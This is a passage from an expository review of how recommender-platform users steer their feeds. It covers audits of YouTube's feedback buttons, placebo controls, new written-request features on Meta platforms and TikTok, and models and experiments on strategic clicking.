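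However, these explanations should apply to every control, and the two studies roughly agree about one of them. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations in Mozilla's experiment and removed 49% of the topic in the audit by Liu and colleagues. The match may be luck, since the measures are so different, but it suggests that repetition is a large part of why the studies differ on other controls. The 6,147 volunteers who rejected any videos rejected 30,314 in total, about five each over several months, while a simulated user could press "Not interested" up to 40 times in a few hours. Blocking a channel probably has most of its effect the first time, so repeating it adds little, while "Not interested" may be a weak signal that has to build up. The results for deleting videos from the watch history also fit this explanation. Deletion prevented 29% of bad recommendations for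 the volunteers, who removed a few videos from a long history, and removed 77% of the topic for the simulated users, who deleted all 40 videos in theirs.

This remains a conjecture because neither study varied the number of presses. A similar audit could test it by comparing one, five and 20 presses. If the conjecture is correct, a viewer who presses "Not interested" a few times a year and decides that it hardly works is right about their own use of the button, but pressing it more often would have more effect.

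### What viewers believe about each button

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. They kept the 274 who passed all their attention checks and weighted the answers by age and gender to match adult American users. Only people who had tried a control to get rid of unwanted recommendations rated how well it worked, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

| Control | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: topic removed from homepage | Users who knew of it | Users' rating |
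|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.10 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.76 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.42 |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% on watched videos, 30% on recommended ones | 94% | 2.52 |

The "Not interested" button was the most effective one in the audit, but 44% of users hadn't known it existed. Among people who had heard of it and had met unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to remove them.

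Liu and colleagues observe that users ranked "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", the reverse of what the audit found. But users' two highest-ranked controls were also the two most effective in Mozilla's experiment, in the same order. Users also preferred "Not interested" to disliking, though Mozilla found the two about equally weak. Most people press these buttons occasionally, as Mozilla's volunteers did, so their ratings may describe their own experience fairly well. They can also check whether the channel button works more easily than they can check the others, since they know which channel they blocked and can see whether it returns.

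The ratings exclude everyone who assumed a control wouldn't work and so never tried it, even though these people's beliefs affect the data most.

By contrast, nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, but only 38% of those who knew about it and had unwanted recommendations had used it to remove them. A dislike could be better evidence of preference than a press of "Not interested", because fewer people use it to steer their recommendations. An engineer who gave both signals the same meaning would be mixing opinions about a video with requests about future recommendations.

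### When silence looks like contentment

Suppose a viewer finds opening the menu and pressing "Not interested" a small nuisance, worth −1 to them, and expects a press to spare them five videos worth −0.5 each. In the choice rule, *r* is −1, *b* is −5 because the press takes videos away, and *v* is −0.5. The sum is −1 + 2.5 = 1.5, so the viewer presses with probability 0.82.

The viewer then sees some of the videos return and decides that the button does nothing. Now *b* is zero, the sum is −1, and they press with probability 0.27, though they dislike the videos as much as before. Someone who doesn't mind the videos has a *v* of zero, so their sum is also −1 and they press with the same probability, however effective they think the button is. A preference learner that measures dislike by rejections can't distinguish a viewer who has given up on the button from one who doesn't mind the videos.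 It may also respond to the drop in rejections by recommending more of the same, which would strengthen the viewer's belief that the button does nothing.

Users who never press "Not interested" may be content with their videos, resigned to them, or unaware of the button. The last two are common enough to matter. In one survey, 44% of users didn't know about the button, and in the other, 39.3% of people who had used feed controls had seen no effect.

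The effort a control takes also affects how much feedback users give. Mozilla's extra button took one click, while YouTube's own controls took at least two. Volunteers with the extra button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those without it. Individuals varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant, but among volunteers who gave 50 or fewer pieces of feedback, the rates were 50 and 23, a statistically significant difference. The button was randomly assigned, so both groups should have had about the same number of grievances. This means that YouTube's menus alone missed more than half of the complaints that an easier button would collect. Convenience may not be the whole reason, because the label "Stop Recommending" also implies a stronger effect than "Not interested".

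Mozilla's extension recorded the time of every press, so its data could show whether people with the placebo button stopped pressing it sooner than people whose button worked. If they did, that would show that users' beliefs about the button follow their experience with it. Mozilla's published comparison combines all the groups with a button, so it doesn't show this difference.

Some viewers who lose faith in the buttons try to steer their recommendations through what they watch instead. In Mozilla's survey, people mentioned deliberately avoiding or ignoring videos 224 times, and some of them had wanted to watch what they avoided. One stayed away from "guilty pleasure" videos to keep such videos out of their recommendations. Another wouldn't click on an appealing video for fear that politically extreme ones would follow. Engineers are less likely to look for feedback in these viewing choices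 than in button presses.

Others hid what they watched. Whenever a friend recommended a Super Bowl commercial, one person logged out of YouTube to watch it, then logged back in. Respondents' answers included 73 mentions of making a separate account for certain videos and 43 of private browsing. These workarounds resemble the test in which a service promises not to record clicks. What people watched in private is probably better evidence of what they enjoy than what they watched while logged in, but it is missing from the account that YouTube uses to learn their tastes.

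### Sliders that do nothing

People can also credit a control with effects it doesn't have. *The illusion of control* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2018) reports an interview study and an online study of an experimental feed whose settings sometimes worked and sometimes produced random results. Viewers were more satisfied when the feed had controls, whether or not the controls worked. If the posts didn't match a setting, people often blamed themselves, as some of the Facebook users in Illinois had done when they missed their friends' posts. People who blame themselves for a broken control will keep using it, and an engineer who judges the control by how often people use it will think it serves them well.

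The slider in that study raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale, a large effect for a control that shuffles posts. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in a larger study, *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*. They analysed data from 762 people, drawn from a panel chosen at random from American households, who each browsed a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had an identical slider that sorted posts into random batches, and some had no slider. Another group had a button that swapped the first two threads, to test whether clicking on something was satisfying in itself.

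The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the same seven-point scale. A follow-up with 123 regular Twitter users, which copied more of the original design, also found only a small effect. One reason is that fewer than a third of the people who had a slider used it, and an unused slider had no effect. Among those who used the fake slider, the estimated probability of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. This effect seems to come from expecting the control to work, because the button that swapped two threads had little effect.

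*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports similar results from a broader set of 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. The experiments tested choices between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, and having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted. So it would be a mistake to assume that platforms can keep people happy with controls that do nothing. The more lasting finding from 2018 may be that people couldn't tell which controls worked.

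People gave the fake slider credit it didn't deserve, yet many of Mozilla's volunteers thought YouTube's buttons were useless, even though the buttons have some real effect. The difference is most likely due to timing, because moving the slider immediately changed the posts on the screen, whereas pressing "Not interested" changes a few of the next thousand recommendations. People seem to judge a control by the change they can see, which is a poor guide to whether it has done what they asked.

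### Asking for posts in words

Since 2025, several platforms have let people say what they want to see. Meta began testing "Your Algorithm" on Instagram's short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in June 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Instagram shows people a list of topics it has inferred from their activity, which they can then edit. A headline on the same launch noted that people can't ask for more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

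Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature* recounts that people on Threads, Meta's text-based network, had been writing joking posts addressed to the algorithm. In February 2026, Meta turned these posts into a working feature. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a public post beginning "Dear Algo" changes its author's feed for three days, and that anyone who reposts it gets the same change. A private version, "Your Algo", followed in June. Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026) describes it along with TikTok's settings, which combine sliders for broad topics with keyword filters.

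| Control | How a person asks | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" | Edits a list of inferred topics | No time limit reported |
| Threads, "Dear Algo" | Writes or reposts a public request | Three days |
| Threads, "Your Algo" | Makes a private request | One, three or seven days |
| TikTok, "Manage Topics" | Moves a slider for each topic, or filters keywords | No time limit reported |

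On 13 October 2026 Meta announced Facebook controls that let users describe their interests in their own words. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session (Trattner, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, 2026). According to Postoria's guide for marketers, *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" may also get follow-up questions, and language models help interpret the answers. Those answers could be especially useful to a system that learns preferences, since they may reveal why somebody rejected a post.

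How well these controls work is harder to establish. Neither Meta's announcement of Dear Algo nor the overview in Ammon News includes figures for how much a request changes a feed. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, said in June 2026 that some further features "might not work", but he was talking about experiments still under way. The two YouTube audits don't show how well the new controls work, because they tested older buttons on a different platform. Mozilla's method would work well for testing the new controls. An extension could pass on some people's requests and silently drop other people's, and researchers could then compare the feeds.

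### What a written request leaves open

Written requests remove some of the guesswork. The listener who withheld a thumbs-up from a song they enjoyed could now give it one and ask for variety in words, instead of using a single button to express both what they enjoyed and what they wanted next. They also wouldn't have to work out which pattern of clicks, skips and pauses will get the recommendations they want, as people do when they train a feed through watch time.

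But the listener will press the thumb button freely only if they believe it no longer affects what they get. On Facebook it still might, because Meta combines written instructions with the signals it already used. On Threads, a temporary request can have lasting effects. Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* reports that, according to Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, engaging with many of the requested posts should teach the main algorithm that the user wants such posts all the time. Someone who asks for three days of basketball posts during the playoffs therefore has to guess how many they can engage with before Threads keeps showing them basketball permanently.

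A request also describes what someone wants to see over the next few days, which may differ from what they value. One of Meta's examples is someone who wants to see less about a TV show because they haven't caught up on it yet. That person is probably a fan of the show. A system that learns preferences would get theirs backwards if it recorded the request as dislike, much as Facebook did with people who hid posts they had liked. With the three-day limit, the mistake would affect the feed only briefly, unless engineers also used the request as training data about the person's tastes.

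A Dear Algo post is public, so people may ask only for things they don't mind their followers knowing about. Reposting someone else's request also applies it to the reposter's own feed, so a person who shares a friend's request because it's funny tells the system that they want the same thing. The private version lets people make requests without their followers seeing them, and gives them less reason to ask for something just for show.

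TikTok explains what each topic covers ("Creative arts" includes painting and graphic design, for example). Its keyword filters extend to related terms, so filtering "remodeling" also removes "renovation". Users don't have to list synonyms, but someone who is tired of kitchen makeovers and likes videos about restoring old churches might lose both. They would have trouble noticing, because the feed doesn't show which videos were removed.

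Threads adds a note to posts that it shows because of a user's request. This lets people check whether asking for more podcasts has worked, and it should make their beliefs more accurate. It can't do the same for a request to see less of something, since a post that never appears can't carry a note. YouTube's buttons were hard to judge for the same reason, and more expressive controls don't solve the problem. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a tool for the social network Bluesky that turns people's actions into a visible list of preferences and ranks posts by fixed rules. Ten people compared three versions of it, from simple to elaborate. Their experience depended more on whether they could check and repair the results than on how many controls they had. The sample is small, but the finding fits what happened with the slider and the YouTube buttons.

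The hardest case is when people ask for one thing and then do another. Trattner, who studies news recommenders, imagines someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are good, but the feed keeps showing stories about the illness. The feed should clearly obey a request to stop. The right response is less clear when someone asks for less celebrity gossip and then opens the next gossip video they see. They may have changed their mind, which the system could miss if it ignored the click. But they may have given in to the kind of impulse the request was meant to guard against, and following the click would undo that request.

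Meta announced the Facebook controls without publishing a formula for how much weight a written preference gets, according to Postoria, so users have to guess whether their written preferences or their clicks count for more. Users who suspect that one click on a gossip video will cancel their request for less gossip have to keep avoiding even the videos they would enjoy, so they still click as strategically as they did before they could make requests.

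## Training a TikTok feed by watching, skipping and liking

TikTok users can steer their feeds just by watching or skipping videos. The app's main screen, the For You page, plays one short video at a time and repeats it until the user swipes to the next. Every video therefore produces a dwell time, the length of time the user stayed on it, whether or not they meant to express an opinion. A viewer who does nothing on a page of thumbnails reveals very little by comparison. Someone who watches 20-second videos on TikTok for half an hour produces about 90 dwell times, perhaps without pressing like once.

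Dwell time would be an ambiguous sign of interest even if nobody tried to steer their feed. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users. One described getting distracted and leaving the phone while a video played over and over, "so it assumes I'm interested." Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, surveyed 100 American TikTok users, one of whom kept getting the same kind of video after watching it mostly as background noise.

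Short video also makes it easy to steer the feed. Users have to find the "Not interested" option before they can press it, but swiping two seconds sooner takes no extra effort. In the choice rule, the immediate value *r* of swiping a little early or late is close to zero, so the decision depends mostly on what the person expects to see afterwards.

### Swiping fast, lingering and liking on purpose

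Vera and Ghosh chose 14 people who could name a kind of video they kept trying to avoid, such as wedding videos, stand-up comedy or "thirst traps" (sexually suggestive posts). Nine tried to get rid of these videos by scrolling past them quickly, because they believed TikTok counted the time they spent on a video. Four engaged more with the videos they did want, for example by commenting on them or searching for more. Only two had used the "Not interested" button, and both said it was hard to find.

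Lingering on purpose is more likely to mislead a system that learns preferences than swiping past an unwanted video. One person in the survey by Haupt and colleagues made sure to finish videos from the "correct" categories, "even if I am not interested in that particular video", and to skip videos from the wrong ones. Another sometimes liked animal videos and comedy without enjoying them, because the feed had become too dark. The system would record that this person liked animals and comedy, when they mainly wanted a break from dark videos.

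To measure part of what people believed about the system, Haupt and colleagues also asked which of several videos they would watch if they wanted more sport in their feeds. Most chose one about beard cutting in one scenario and one about weight loss in another. To get less make-up content, most chose American football or weightlifting. More than half of the respondents explained their choices by whether the content was traditionally for men or for women, about 20% used other stereotypes, and only about 10% relied on how similar the videos were. Those who relied on gender expected the algorithm to sort viewers the same way, so a man who wants fewer make-up videos might watch football that bores him. If the algorithm doesn't link the two subjects this way, his feedback is misinformed, and he gets football as well as make-up.

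Some people steer their feed by avoiding interaction. A respondent in the survey by Fedorova and colleagues refused to interact with anything political, except to filter or block it, because "engaging in politics is just too dangerous." That person may follow politics closely, but their recorded activity would include no comments on political content and many blocks.

Another way to control what a system learns is to keep several accounts, as some of Mozilla's YouTube volunteers did. In the TikTok interviews, one man described the opposite situation, in which several people used one account. He shared the account with his wife, and he blamed a stream of videos about antibiotics on a friend who had borrowed his phone to search for a health problem. Because the feedback on that account came from three people, one viewer's beliefs can't explain it.

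### Which theories hold up

Many of the people Vera and Ghosh interviewed had little success in stopping videos on a subject they didn't want. One filtered out "wedding", "bride", "marriage" and several related words. Videos with those words disappeared, but other wedding videos kept appearing under hashtags that weren't on the list. Blocking an account removed only that account's videos. Another participant couldn't get rid of videos about perfect daily routines and eventually deleted their account. Vera and Ghosh call this "algorithmic persistence", meaning that users see the algorithm keep recommending a subject despite their efforts to stop it.

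The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers recruited people who had unwanted content to talk about. Someone who swiped past three wedding videos and never saw another would have had less reason to volunteer.

Audits with simulated users can test these theories more directly. Vera and Ghosh summarise an audit of TikTok by Boeker and Urman (2022), which found that an account's recommendations were most influenced by its follows, its likes and how much of each video it watched. So the nine people who paid attention to their swiping speed were right that viewing time matters. Participants may have underrated follows, since only two of the 14 mentioned managing who they followed as a way to remove unwanted videos.

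A larger audit, *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025), examined YouTube's equivalent of the For You page. It started from 4,000 videos about Russia, the Russia–Ukraine war, China or the South China Sea dispute, and followed a chain of 50 recommendations from each. Every chain was run twice. In one run, the program left each video after three seconds. In the other, it stayed for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant a language model judged the title. The same model scored how closely the recommendations matched the subject, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant).

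| Subject | Cumulative relevance, every video skipped | Cumulative relevance, relevant videos watched for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Russia in general | 8.10 | 15.92 |
| Russia–Ukraine war | 6.82 | 8.45 |
| China in general | 5.14 | 12.88 |
| South China Sea dispute | 5.06 | 5.75 |

Watching relevant videos for longer roughly doubled the relevance of recommendations about Russia in general and more than doubled it for China. It made much less difference for the two narrower subjects. Even with longer viewing, the average relevance score rarely exceeded 0.35 out of 2, so most recommendations had little to do with the subject. Viewers who linger on videos about one war may therefore get somewhat more videos about it, mixed in with many on other subjects, and could easily conclude that lingering doesn't work.

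This audit supports the theory that attention to a subject brings more of it, but it doesn't show that swiping past a subject quickly removes it. The program that skipped everything treated all subjects alike, so its swipes couldn't signal dislike of a particular one. It also ran in signed-out sessions with no viewing history, while people usually start swiping after a subject has filled their feeds. A better test would give automated accounts a history of wedding videos, then have some swipe past weddings while watching everything else. Liu and colleagues tested YouTube's buttons in a similar way.

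| What users believe | Relevant evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for longer brings more of a subject | Both audits | Well, though less for narrow subjects on Shorts |
| Likes and follows change the feed | The TikTok audit | Well |
| An accidental replay counts as interest | Both audits, indirectly | Plausible, but neither isolated replays |
| A fast swipe gets rid of a subject | Interviews | Uncertain, and many users report little success |
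| One search can fill the feed for weeks | Interviews | Uncertain |
| TikTok shows viral videos regardless of taste | A published description of its ranking | Plausible |

The last theory fits an account by Chen and Shi (2022), which Vera and Ghosh also summarise. They describe TikTok as scoring a new video and showing it to more people if the first viewers respond well. Someone may therefore see a viral video without doing anything to ask for it.

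The search theory is uncertain. One participant complained of five weeks of videos on a subject after a single search. TikTok may give searches a lot of weight, but viewers can also prolong the effect, because the system records the few seconds they spend checking whether a video is on the same subject.

### Feeds and identity

People care more about their feed when it seems to describe who they are. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) compare TikTok's algorithm to a crystal because it reflects a user's self-concept, which has several sides and changes over time. Users who see the algorithm this way have a reason to correct the feed when they don't recognise themselves in it, even if they don't mind the videos.

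*For You, or For"You"?* (Simpson and Semaan, 2021) drew on interviews with 16 LGBTQ+ users and found that the For You page both affirmed and violated their identities, and that they had developed their own practices for dealing with this. A follow-up, *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm* (Simpson, Hamann and Semaan, 2022), found that LGBTQ+ users enjoyed TikTok but never felt that they had fully tamed it. Simpson told CU Boulder's news site that many people on the app were having an "Oh, I'm seeing me" moment even as others experienced the suppression of queer content.

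*We're not all construction workers* (2024), based on interviews with 19 Latinx users and a survey of 59, reports a similar mixture. People deliberately built feeds that reflected their identities positively, but violent videos, stereotypes and assumptions about which language they spoke kept interrupting those feeds. Someone who swipes past a stereotyped video about Latinos wants better ones, but a system that uses broad categories could respond by showing fewer videos about Latinos of any kind. To prevent this, the user might watch a mediocre video about Latinos to the end.

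Other users suspect that the algorithm is biased. Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 American TikTok users who believed that the algorithm suppressed content connected with marginalised groups. The users mentioned race and ethnicity, body size, disability, class, LGBTQ identity and political causes. The paper calls this belief the Identity Strainer Theory, because users imagine the algorithm as a strainer that filters out certain identities.

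The theory can change people's feedback whether or not it's true. A person who thinks that TikTok hides videos by disabled creators may like every one that gets through, including the dull ones. Another person with the same belief may decide that it's pointless to engage with them. A system would infer that the first person is very interested and the second is indifferent, though they might enjoy the videos equally. The audits of viewing time can't show whether TikTok suppresses these videos, because neither compared how widely it distributes equally good videos by different groups of creators.

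### How common this is

Interviews with people who have thought hard about their feeds will overstate how many users deliberately steer them. The survey of TikTok and Netflix users in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui et al., 2025) is a better guide. The two groups were about equally likely to steer their recommendations by liking or disliking content, but TikTok users were much more likely to scroll faster past unwanted content or change how they interacted with other content.

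That gap makes sense if steering a short-video feed takes little effort. However, the figures for implicit feedback are less certain than those for thumbs. People could tick a strategic reason for using thumbs, getting more or less of something, but the question about unwanted content covered only what they did. Someone who scrolls faster past a bad video may simply dislike it. The question also covered advertisements, which most people skip without any theory of how the algorithm works.

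About 60 of the 100 people in the survey by Haupt and colleagues said they did something to influence their feeds. About 21% made sure to watch what they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and similar signals. The respondents were mostly aged 30 to 59, older than typical TikTok users, and all worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The survey relied on self-reports, but Cen and colleagues also found strategic behaviour in a randomised music experiment.

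### Standing out from the majority

Haupt and colleagues used their survey to build a mathematical model of why people exaggerate their tastes. In the model, a platform first shows a new user a mixture of videos and then decides which kind to recommend. The platform aims to make the user happy, and the user knows exactly how it decides. The platform's only mistake is to assume that, during this trial period, people watch whatever they enjoy.

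Suppose the larger group of users likes football clips, a smaller group likes birdwatching clips, and both groups like comedy. Birdwatchers enjoy 90% of birdwatching clips and 90% of comedy clips, but no football. Watching a clip they enjoy scores 1, watching one they don't enjoy scores −1, and skipping scores 0. Users get one clip on average during the trial period, with each kind equally likely, and the recommendations that follow count for twice as much per clip enjoyed.

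In the first case, birdwatchers make up 45% of users. The platform recommends birdwatching to anyone who watched a birdwatching clip or watched nothing at all, and football to everyone else. Users who watched nothing get birdwatching because football fans almost always enjoy two of the three kinds of clip, so they are less likely to finish the trial without watching anything. A birdwatcher who watches everything they enjoy gets 0.6 from the trial on average. But there is a 19% chance that they will watch comedy and no birdwatching, and the platform will then classify them as a football fan. Their later recommendations are worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 1.45, for a total of about 2.05.

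If the birdwatcher skips all comedy, the trial is worth only 0.3, but the platform is then certain to recommend birdwatching, which is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the total rises to 2.10. Birdwatchers therefore skip comedy, and the platform treats them as disliking it, although they enjoy nine comedy clips out of ten.

If birdwatchers make up only 10% of users, someone who watched nothing is more likely to be a football fan, so the platform recommends birdwatching only to people who watched at least one birdwatching clip. Skipping comedy no longer helps birdwatchers, but they gain by watching every birdwatching clip, including the one in ten that bores them, because this makes them easier to recognise. Their total rises from about 1.07 to 1.08, and the platform overestimates how much they like birdwatching.

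| Share of birdwatchers | Honest viewing | Best strategy | Result of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2.05 | Skip all comedy | 2.10 |
| 10% | 1.07 | Watch even the dull birdwatching clips | 1.08 |

Haupt and colleagues identify both distortions, but their published example has some slips. The minority in it makes up more than half of all users, and its members use both strategies at once, which the example's payoffs don't justify. With realistic group sizes, the same payoffs produce one distortion when the minority is large and the other when it is small.

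The gains are tiny, which is a reason to doubt that people would work them out, but the error in the platform's data can still be large. In the first case, a birdwatcher gains about 2% by skipping comedy, while the platform's estimate of how much comedy they enjoy falls from 90% to zero.

Exaggeration can also hurt the rest of the minority. Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups, each member would do at least as well if the others in their group stopped distorting what they watched. The platform learns what birdwatchers are like from all of them together, so if most exaggerate, it has more trouble recognising one who doesn't. Personalisation may not be worthwhile in this example, because recommending comedy to everyone would give birdwatchers a total of 2.4 and no reason to hide anything.

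A less drastic remedy is for the platform to promise to ignore comedy when choosing recommendations. Birdwatchers could then watch comedy freely, although the platform might recognise fewer birdwatchers. The survey asked about a broader version, a private mode in which TikTok would record nothing. About 30% of respondents said they would watch different things. Nine people would watch videos they now avoid because they don't want to be shown more like them, nine would explore new subjects, and ten would watch things they didn't want to be associated with. Fourteen said they wouldn't change because they wanted TikTok to keep personalising their feeds.

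Users in the model know the platform's rule, but real users have only folk theories about it. A birdwatcher might wrongly believe that watching comedy brings football videos into the feed, and skip comedy without improving the feed. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that what happens when users act on mistaken theories is an open question.

Exaggeration may also help a minority by making it easier to identify. Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies how errors in measuring tastes affect the share of recommendations that goes to minority content. If a platform has 90 football fans and ten birdwatchers, and its data are pure noise, its best guess for everybody is football, so birdwatching gets no recommendations. If the data clearly identify 80 football fans but can't separate the other ten from the birdwatchers, the platform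 may recommend birdwatching to all 20. Birdwatching's share can therefore range from 0% to 20%, but it can't exceed 10% when errors affect both groups symmetrically. A birdwatcher who exaggerates makes the errors less symmetric, and may get better recommendations even though the record of their tastes is less accurate.

### Likes that are meant for other people's feeds

A like can also express support for a creator. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 57 of the 100 respondents thought their interactions affected what other people saw, and another 28 weren't sure. Twenty had interacted with something to spread it. Of these, 16 were promoting people or sources they liked or morally supported, and six mentioned some form of charity. One respondent saw a TikTok video in which a woman who was raising money asked viewers to help the video reach more people. The respondent liked, shared, saved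 and commented on it. In the log, these four actions look like strong interest, but they don't show that the respondent wanted to see more fundraising videos.

Twenty respondents had held back for other people's sake. Eight wanted to stop content they considered harmful from spreading, and seven gave political reasons. Two avoided certain content so that others wouldn't learn what the system recommended to them.

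Concern for creators can also keep users from giving negative feedback. The man who shared his TikTok account with his wife wanted to block the people whose videos annoyed him. His wife, who made videos herself, asked him not to, saying it wasn't their fault. A system could interpret the lack of blocks as a sign that he didn't mind the videos.

Estimates of how common such support is depend on the question asked. Peng and colleagues asked whether people watched, listened to or liked things they didn't particularly enjoy in order to be polite or support the creator. Only 11% said they did so on TikTok and 7% on Netflix, and about 4% on each platform said they had liked such things because of social pressure. These figures leave out people who enjoy a video and also want to help its creator. Their likes are less of a problem for a system learning preferences, because they correctly show that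 the person enjoyed the video, even if not how much.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* predicted that users' strategic behaviour would be limited and often aimed at promoting their favourite creators. The surveys suggest that steering one's own feed is much more common than promoting creators. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, more than three times as many people had interacted with something to change their own recommendations as to change other people's. The prediction could still be right that only a small share of interactions are strategic, since the surveys count people rather than clicks.

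Support for creators has more effect when people organise. Some users who believe that TikTok suppresses certain groups deliberately interact with those groups' videos to get them into more feeds. Fedorova and colleagues model this kind of campaign using a collaborative filtering recommender that discards weak patterns in users' ratings as noise. If few people share a taste, the recommender may discard the pattern for that taste and show those people popular items instead.

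A small example shows how a campaign could help. Suppose 100 readers rate a popular book 1, four other readers rate a niche book 1, and every other rating is zero. Each book's ratings form a pattern. The pattern's strength, called its singular value, is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 10 for the popular book and 2 for the niche one. If the recommender discards any pattern weaker than 3, it loses the niche pattern and recommends the popular book to the niche readers.

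Now 40 of the popular book's readers give the niche book a rating of 0.5, although they have no interest in it. The weaker of the two patterns rises to about 3.1, enough for the recommender to keep it, so the four niche readers get the book they want. The 40 readers still get the popular book, because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the recommender would have started showing it to them as well.

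Fedorova and colleagues prove that a campaign can work in this way when the minority's tastes differ enough from the majority's and the campaigners choose a suitable rating. They also show that it can benefit the platform by making recommendations more accurate and increasing total engagement, so people who see themselves as protesting against the algorithm may be improving it.

They tested the idea by training a language model on data from the book site Goodreads to recommend young-adult books from 2015, based on what people had read before. They then retrained it on altered data, in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books also added niche books and authors to their records. The people who preferred those niche books got significantly better recommendations, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed. The campaign was simulated, so it doesn't show that thousands of real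 readers would coordinate this well.

The model could also explain the suppression that Karizat and colleagues heard about. A recommender can neglect a minority because it has too little data to detect the group's tastes. Users could therefore be right that their group's videos are missing but wrong that TikTok removes them deliberately. They respond by liking those videos whether or not they enjoy them, which might work in either case. But it would also make the recommender's record of what they enjoy less accurate, just as the 40 readers' records now show a mild interest in a book they never wanted to read.

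## A music player experiment that changed only what users were told

Interviews and surveys can't establish that a belief about an algorithm changes how people click. Someone who thinks TikTok counts viewing time may have different tastes from someone who doesn't, and because the two behave differently, TikTok also shows them different videos. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2024 study by building a music player that played everyone songs chosen at random from the same pool. The researchers varied only what they told people about the study and how the system learned. Since the songs were the same on average, differences between the groups had to come from what people had read.

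### Naive and strategic listeners

The experiment starts from a simple model. At each step a platform offers an item *Z*, and the person responds with some behaviour *B*, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing like. The response gives them a payoff *U*(*Z*, *B*). A naive policy picks the behaviour with the highest payoff now:

naive response to *Z* = the *B* that maximises *U*(*Z*, *B*)

A strategic policy maximises the expected total over all *T* steps:

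strategic policy = the policy that maximises the expected value of *U*(*Z*1, *B*1) + *U*(*Z*2, *B*2) + … up to step *T*

The expected total depends on which algorithm the person believes the platform uses. The model doesn't include how the platform actually chooses, so a person can follow the strategic policy perfectly and still be misinformed about the algorithm.

In one of the paper's examples, someone would enjoy a cat video but expects that engaging with it will bring them only cat videos afterwards. Suppose engaging is worth 1 now, each later cat video is worth 0.2, and each video in a mixed feed is worth 0.5. In a session of four videos, engaging gives 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 and holding back gives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so a strategic viewer engages. With five videos, the totals are 1.8 and 2.0, so they hold back. A naive viewer engages in both cases.

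The model therefore suggests two tests of whether people are naive. A naive person behaves the same whatever they believe about the algorithm and whether or not they expect recommendations to follow. If changing either belief changes people's behaviour, some of them aren't naive. In the earlier choice rule, telling people which signals count changes *b*, the effect they expect from a press, and telling them that no recommendations will follow should make *b* zero.

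### What the researchers told people

The researchers recruited 750 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online panel. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behaviour was more than four standard deviations from the average, which left 657. Participants listened in five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart each song, or jump ahead within it. The songs came from a bank of 196 top sellers in 16 genres.

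At the start, half of the participants read that the study was testing an algorithm for music discovery, which would learn their preferences and then recommend songs for them to judge. The other half read that the study was meant to find out what music the general population likes, with no mention of recommendations.

In a warm-up session, the researchers then asked everyone to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the next session, they randomly assigned each person to see one of three messages. One said that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another said the same about dwell time. The third repeated the request to behave as on Spotify or Pandora and did not mention what the algorithm used. The three messages and two study descriptions combined to make six groups.

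None of the ten questions in the closing survey asked whether participants had believed the message. The experiment controlled what they read, but that did not guarantee they believed it. Any participants who skimmed or doubted the message would have made the measured effects smaller.

### More ratings, fewer ratings and faster skipping

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes per session | Other changes |
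|---|---|---|
| Told that likes and dislikes count, compared with no information | 2.9 more | Dwell times varied less from song to song (not significant) |
| Told that dwell time counts, compared with no information | 3.0 fewer | Dwell times varied more from song to song (not significant) |
| Promised recommendations, compared with no promise | 3.6 more | 3.0 more skips within five seconds, 6.9 more clicks on other player controls, shorter listening |

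On average, participants rated 11.7 songs if they had read that likes and dislikes counted, and 6.4 if they had read that dwell time counted. An engineer who saw only the two groups' logs might conclude that the first group had much stronger opinions about music.

The share of people who rated at most one song also depended on what they were told counted. It was 15% among people told nothing about this, 4% among those told that ratings counted, and 23% among those told that dwell time did. The promise of recommendations hardly affected this share (15% with the promise and 14% without), but it raised the share who gave more than 20 ratings from 6% to 17%. It seems to have made active people more active without getting people who don't rate songs to start.

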